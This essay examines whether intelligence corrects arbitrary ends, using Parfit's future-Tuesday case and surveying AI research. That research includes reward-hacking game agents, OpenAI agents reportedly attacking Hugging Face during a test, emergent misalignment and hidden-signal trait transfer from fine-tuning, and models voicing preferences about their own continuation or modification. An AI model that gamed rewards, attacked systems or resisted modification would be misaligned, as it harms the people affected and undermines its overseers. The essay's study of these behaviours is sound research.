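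For someone who believes in objective reasons, the most promising agent is one that wants to do whatever is worth doing and is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that pain on Tuesdays matters as much as pain on other days, and that otherwise it does not matter at all. It can then give pain on Tuesdays a weight of *p*. In the example with three patients, the schedule that leaves C in agony has an expected badness of 3 + 20*p*, and the schedule that spares C has one of 4 + 6*p*. Sparing C is better whenever *p* is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent, so the agent would spare C even if it was 90 per cent sure that pain on Tuesdays did not matter.

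A good argument could change this agent's behaviour by raising *p*, but its final end would stay the same. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a machine whose goal is one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the machine learns the answer, it will change what it does without needing a new utility function.

An agent that already wants to do what is worth doing has a motive to respond to reasons about what is worth wanting. This solves the problem of motivation only for agents that start with that end. The agent also needs a way to recognise evidence about what matters, and people who disagree about Parfit's future Tuesday case are likely to disagree about that evidence too.

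### Minds that learn what to want

Real machines might start with such unsettled ends because, as the forum post on superintelligence observes, engineers cannot simply write values into an advanced system. They train it and get whatever values the training produces. This supports a stronger argument than the post makes. A paperclip maximiser with a fixed end would have good reason to defend it. But a machine that learned its ends while learning to reason might begin with a confused mixture of concerns. Before it had a definite end to protect, it might notice that some of those concerns were not worth having.

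The post compares this with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our desires for reproduction, but it also gave us a general ability to reason, which we have used to reject some of those desires. The author thinks we used it to see that ignoring future Tuesdays is irrational. They also expect a superintelligence to know truths that nobody can observe, such as those of mathematics, and see no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths too.

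The post's author argues that being able to imagine a brilliant machine that never questions paperclips does not make one likely. We can also imagine a machine that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we would not expect to meet one. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast, though not to Bostrom, whose thesis is about what is possible. The author gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds and still puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 per cent.

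The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because people judge future Tuesday indifference irrational without ever having had it, and nobody has reasoned their way out of it. Slaveholders who freed their slaves on principle are a better example, since they came to reject an attitude they had held themselves. But they usually cared about some people already and came to see that others were no different. A machine with both humane and senseless concerns might improve in the same way, but one that cared only about paperclips would have no humane concern to extend.

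Historical evidence that intelligence improves people's ends is also hard to interpret. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. But many of them were Jewish or had Jewish families, and the regime had dismissed or threatened them, so they did not need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with it.

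One commenter objected that the post misunderstands Parfit's example. The Tuesday man's fault is that he wants something ridiculous, not that he is ignorant, since he knows how much Tuesday's pain will hurt and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. The commenter argued that assuming a sufficiently intelligent agent would not want this presupposes that the orthogonality thesis is false. The author replied that superintelligent machines would avoid this indifference for the same reason that they would be good at reasoning in general. That would be a good reply if judging ends were part of a single general ability to reason, but the commenter was asking the author to show that it is.

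Another commenter, evidently Chappell, agreed with Parfit that the man's attitude is irrational but denied that intelligence would correct it. The author expected a very intelligent mind to discover moral truths as it would discover truths about what is possible or necessary. Chappell replied that false views about possibility and necessity may be incoherent, in which case good reasoning would expose them, but that false moral views do not seem incoherent. The constant version of the Tuesday man fits his point, since the man's preferences are consistent.

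In the same comment, Chappell compared the possible sets of beliefs to a huge spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible view of the world. Reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, and nothing distinguishes the true one from the rest. A thinker who starts in the wrong place may therefore never reach the truth, however well they reason.

The author answered that reasoning can also reveal deep new truths, and that someone who did not at first find the Tuesday man irrational could come to see that he is by reflecting. But they did not explain how reflection would do this for someone whose views were already coherent.

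The post's argument is more promising for agents whose strange ends depend on ignorance. The author suggests that a machine devoted to paperclips would see that pleasure was more worth pursuing once it had experienced it. If a later version of the hospital scheduler could feel pain, it might have its first reason to wonder about the zero in its code. The argument is less promising for the Tuesday man, who has felt pain all his life and still books the operation for Tuesday.

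## What trained AI systems show about ability and ends

Parfit's Tuesday man is imaginary, and he keeps booking the painful operation because Parfit describes him that way. AI systems are easier to study because researchers can train one to have an odd end, measure how well it plans, and check whether it keeps that end after thinking about it.

A single capable system with an arbitrary end would show that high ability and arbitrary ends can coexist. A tendency for more capable systems to have better ends would not show that they have those ends because they grasped the reasons for them. Language models pick up values from human writing, and companies then train them to behave well, so a model that advises a patient against the Tuesday operation may only be repeating what people usually say.

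In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) cite studies in which the more capable of today's models agree more closely with human moral judgements. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training, and say that a very capable model without such training does not show the same agreement.

### Systems that chased a score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Dung argues that engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward comes often enough for the system to learn from it.

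In some well-known examples from about ten years ago, designers rewarded game-playing systems for scoring points, expecting them to play the game properly, but some of the systems found ways to score without doing so. One moved in circles indefinitely because this kept earning it points. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and the account of it in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

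The circling system combined real skill with a pointless result, as Bostrom's thesis would lead us to expect. But it was skilled at only one game and could not ask whether going in circles was worth doing, so Müller and Cannon could dismiss it as they dismissed AlphaGo. We may also doubt that points were its end. For Dung, ascribing a goal to a system only describes a pattern in its behaviour, and by that standard the system did pursue points. However, a system trained on a reward may come to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, such as a particular place on the screen. Dung accepts that the final goals of systems trained in other ways are harder to identify, and he mentions Butlin's claim that a system trained only on examples of correct answers cannot have goals at all.

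### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

If a language model has ends, its choices should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and calculated which utilities for the outcomes best explained the answers.

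Because models sometimes contradict themselves, each utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

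These utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

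Some of the trade-offs were odd. OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If these are real preferences, one of the more capable models of its time made a distinction as arbitrary as any that Parfit described.

But the preferences that models express may not be real. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. When the researchers removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared again. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so for 48 to 100 per cent of the questions about their stated preferences. Someone who has to choose between two identical chairs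 may take the left one every time without caring which it is.

A model choosing purely at random would produce no ranking, so something must have pushed GPT-4o towards Japan. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, suggest that it may be as trivial as associations with the countries' names. But "no preference" is the answer a company would train its model to give, so neither format clearly shows what, if anything, the model prefers.

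Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the finding about coherence directly. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing. They then compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model chooses relief from a mild pain over some alternative, it ought to be at least as likely to choose relief from a severe one. A set of seven comparisons passes only if the model never becomes less likely to choose the outcome as it improves. For three sizes of GPT-5.4, these percentages passed:

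| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3 | 58.6 |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, and time to reason affected coherence more than size did. The test is strict, since one small dip in seven comparisons counts as a failure. Other language models also did much of the writing and checking of the seven versions. Still, the result casts serious doubt on the idea that models develop coherent values simply by getting larger.

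The constant version of the Tuesday man would pass this test. Suppose the seven versions describe an operation on Tuesday that hurts less and less. He would be equally likely to choose each of them over any given alternative, so his preference would never fall as the pain decreased. Ajayi and colleagues also asked models to choose between versions of the same outcome. He would do badly on that task, because he would have to guess whether a Tuesday pain of 10 is better than one of 1,000.

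Even coherent answers may be a poor guide to what a model will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) calculated utilities for seven recent models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the calculation, but it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Researchers also disagree about whether models become more consistent as they get larger and reason for longer. Graham and colleagues report that Hägele and colleagues (2026) found a growing share of the models' errors to be random. When Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same data, most ordinary measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

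### Preferences about time

Parfit's man cares about when a pain occurs, so experiments on how models treat time come closer to his case. Mazeika and colleagues gave models a choice between $1,000 now and some multiple of it one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also describes human choices fairly well. This pattern became clearer in larger models. On a hyperbolic curve, an amount *A* that arrives in *D* days has a present value of *A* / (1 + *kD*), where a higher *k* means more impatience.

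*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the discount rate *k* at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models tested. Suppose someone can have $60 today or $100 in 60 days. At the human rate, the $100 is worth 100 / 1.78, or about $56, so she takes the $60. If both payments are delayed by 100 days, they are worth about $26 and $32, so she prefers to wait for the $100. After the 100 days, she will change her mind and take the $60, much as Parfit's original man changes his at midnight on Monday. At a rate of 0.005, a model would wait in both cases, because the $100 is worth about $77 against $60 in the first and about $56 against $40 in the second.

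The evidence does not show that models are wiser than people about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. If reasoning revealed the right attitude to time, we would expect it to move both models the same way, unless one had started out too patient and the other too impatient. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before they answer, chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones in ways that did not fit any standard pattern of discounting. These attitudes seem to depend heavily on the question, which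 makes them poor candidates for final ends.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a test of pure planning. A model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Their main model, the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the late payment about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones were right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. Greater ability helped models choose the means to meet a deadline, but the test doesn't show whether a more capable model would question a deadline that made no sense.

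None of these experiments uses the Tuesday case, and no other published experiment seems to. Asking a model whether Parfit's man is irrational would show very little, because its training data probably includes what philosophers say about him.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can also change a model's conduct by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the researchers trained them on secure code, or on the insecure code presented as educational. So the models seem to have learned something about the purpose of the code as well as its contents.

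Others have reproduced this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned one model on a narrow medical task, one on finance and one on sport, and collected 1,344 answers from each to unrelated prompts. Respectively, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. These rates are high for such narrow training, but most answers were still acceptable.

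The explanation seems to lie in what models learn from human writing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of activity inside models that correspond to unpleasant characters, and found that bad training data strengthens them. A small amount of harmless training data could reverse the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened single patterns of this kind in well-behaved models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination.

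A model can even become misaligned through training on numbers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too. Nobody gave it an argument for behaving badly, so its conduct changed without its grasping any reason. A model's conduct could presumably improve in the same way, so good conduct in a capable model is weak evidence that it understands anything about what is worth wanting.

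Graham and colleagues tested several of these models on school mathematics problems to see how much ability they kept. Most did as well as before, but the model trained on insecure code lost 16 percentage points, and one trained to cheat on its tasks lost 20. These two were also the least coherent. The simpler explanation is that crude training damaged both their judgement about ends and their other abilities, though someone who believes, like Railton, that the two have a common source might see the results as support.

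The incoherence makes it hard to say that these models have bad ends at all. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, choosing questions that were clear and that a sensible agent would not be indifferent about. Another language model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p* is the share of answers that take a given position, the spread of a model's answers is

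*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

and *e* to the power of *H* gives the effective number of positions. Answers that all agree give 1, and an even split between two positions gives 2. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. Fine-tuning multiplied the number by between 1.1 and 2.3.

When asked to describe itself, the model trained on insecure code gave answers that fell into five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's life, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Parfit's Tuesday man has arbitrary ends but keeps them from week to week, whereas a model that changes its account of itself from one answer to the next may have no stable ends at all.

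These experiments also show that researchers can't always change one of a model's concerns without changing others. Unlike the hospital scheduler, a language model trained to ignore pain on Tuesdays might become callous all week. That would show a link among the model's ends, but not between its ends and its ability. A thoroughly callous model that scheduled operations brilliantly would support Bostrom's view better than one with a single odd gap in its concern.

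### Does reflection remove an implanted end?

No study has directly tested whether a capable model would abandon an arbitrary end after thinking about it, but a few have tested something similar. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false beliefs by fine-tuning them on artificial documents. Another model then argued against each belief over four turns of conversation, pointing out the contradictions it caused. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their false beliefs, except for some of the most implausible ones. Beliefs should be easier to correct than ends, because evidence bears on them directly, so this result gives some reason to doubt that a short argument would correct a strange end.

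*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closer to implanting ends. The study produced 30 fine-tuned models from 6,000 dialogues containing statements about what the model was, and these statements changed the models' stated preferences about being modified, replaced or copied. But the models only made single choices in imaginary situations, and the study did not test whether they would act on those preferences.

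Reasoning can also serve an implanted preference. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) trained a model to choose the more immediate of two options. When the model was told to follow principles that favoured the later option, it increasingly produced reasoning that justified the choice it had learned to make. More reasoning therefore need not bring a model closer to the truth about its ends. This does not prove that reflection is useless, since people also justify choices this way.

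*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering questions about their own survival. Most models' answers stayed stable. With longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, became more likely to express a preference for continuing to operate, though its answers often included doubts about whether the preference was real. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the longer reasoning revealed a preference, created one, or led the model to imitate people who write at length about death.

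### What people expect of intelligent machines

In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that many people expect a more intelligent machine to be morally better. In a typical study, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, whose intelligence was very low until a breakthrough made it superhuman. They then judged what else had changed.

In the later studies, Myers and Everett gave participants roughly Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" and separated knowing what is right from wanting to do it. Participants expected a more intelligent agent to know more about moral norms, which is reasonable, but they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one study, the breakthrough raised the average rating of these motives by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom.

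The participants were British volunteers answering questions about imaginary cases, and some may have assumed that anyone able to build such a machine would also make it safe. When Myers and Everett asked directly how the breakthrough would change OmegaAI, participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These studies are evidence about people, not about how machines behave. They may help explain why the orthogonality thesis strikes many people as strange when they first hear it, and why we should be wary of relying on that reaction.

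### A test of the Tuesday case

Researchers could test the question directly by training 20 copies of one language model on hospital schedules like those in the three-patient example. Ten copies would learn from schedules that minimise pain on every day, and ten from schedules that give Tuesday's pain no weight. The patients, the wording and the amount of training would be the same for both groups. Each group needs several copies because training runs vary by chance. Both groups should also train on plenty of ordinary text, since Graham and colleagues found in a few trials that this kept fine-tuned models coherent.

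Next, the researchers would have to check that the Tuesday-blind models had learned the right end. A model might only react to the word "Tuesday", so some problems should give only dates, such as 17 November 2026, which is a Tuesday. Others should involve dentists or physiotherapists, and the researchers should ask each question many times to see whether the answers are stable. They should also check whether the indifference has spread, because models that stop caring about pain on Wednesdays, or start lying to patients, no longer have the end that the experiment is about.

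To compare planning, each group would solve the same problems under both sets of weights:

| | Counting every day | Ignoring Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Their own end | An assignment |
| Tuesday-blind models | An assignment | Their own end |

This test adapts Yudkowsky's example of people who make paperclips for money. If having an arbitrary end makes a planner worse, the Tuesday-blind models should do worse than ordinary models told to ignore pain on future Tuesdays in the same planning tasks. Both groups should also plan things unrelated to pain or dates, such as delivery routes. If two models each solve about 90 per cent of 1,000 problems, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2.6 percentage points, so detecting a smaller effect would require more problems or more models.

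Each model would then consider whether its way of scheduling was sensible, some briefly and some at great length, and schedule a new set of patients. The researchers should judge the result by these schedules, because a model might condemn its indifference to Tuesdays and still act on it. Some models would reflect unaided, some would first read Parfit's argument, and others would first read an equally long and confident argument for ignoring Tuesdays. The researchers should also give this opposing argument to the ordinary models. If Parfit's argument converts the indifferent models and the opposing argument converts the ordinary ones, the models are simply easy to persuade.

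If long reflection does lead the Tuesday-blind models to count pain on Tuesdays, they might have seen a reason to, or they might have gone back to the attitudes of the people whose writing they first learned from. To help separate these explanations, the researchers could train a third group of models with a harmless whim that is just as rare in human writing, such as putting patients in alphabetical order whenever two schedules cause the same pain. If reflection removes the whim as often as the indifference, it is probably just moving the models back toward common human attitudes. If it removes only the indifference, that is better evidence that the models respond to reasons, though the difference could also arise because human writers condemn cruelty more than alphabetical order.

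A more expensive experiment could reduce this problem by training small models from scratch on text in which nobody minds pain on a future Tuesday and nobody discusses Parfit. If these models began to give weight to such pain after long reflection, they would have had no human example of this to copy. They could still have learned from the rest of the text that people usually treat similar cases alike.

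A model that lost its indifference through reasoning in one conversation would normally regain it in the next, because such reasoning does not alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The researchers could train each model on its own conclusions to see whether the change then persisted, and compare it with models trained on their conclusions about an unrelated matter.

The same method could test Parfit's original version of the case. The prompt would give the current day, and researchers would train the model to ignore Tuesday's pain until Tuesday came. On Monday, they would offer it an unchangeable booking for a small fee. A model that could foresee its change of mind should pay the fee.

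Suppose the Tuesday-blind models planned as well as the others and kept their end through long reflection, even as the researchers used larger models. Anyone who expects intelligence to correct ends would then have to say that the correction begins at some higher level of ability. If larger models gave up the indifference more readily than smaller ones but kept the alphabetical whim, we would have less reason to fear that a very capable machine would have such an end by accident, though Bostrom's claim about what is possible could still be true. If the Tuesday-blind models planned worse even by their own standard, and damage from the training could not explain it, opponents of the orthogonality thesis would have the kind of evidence Dung says they need.
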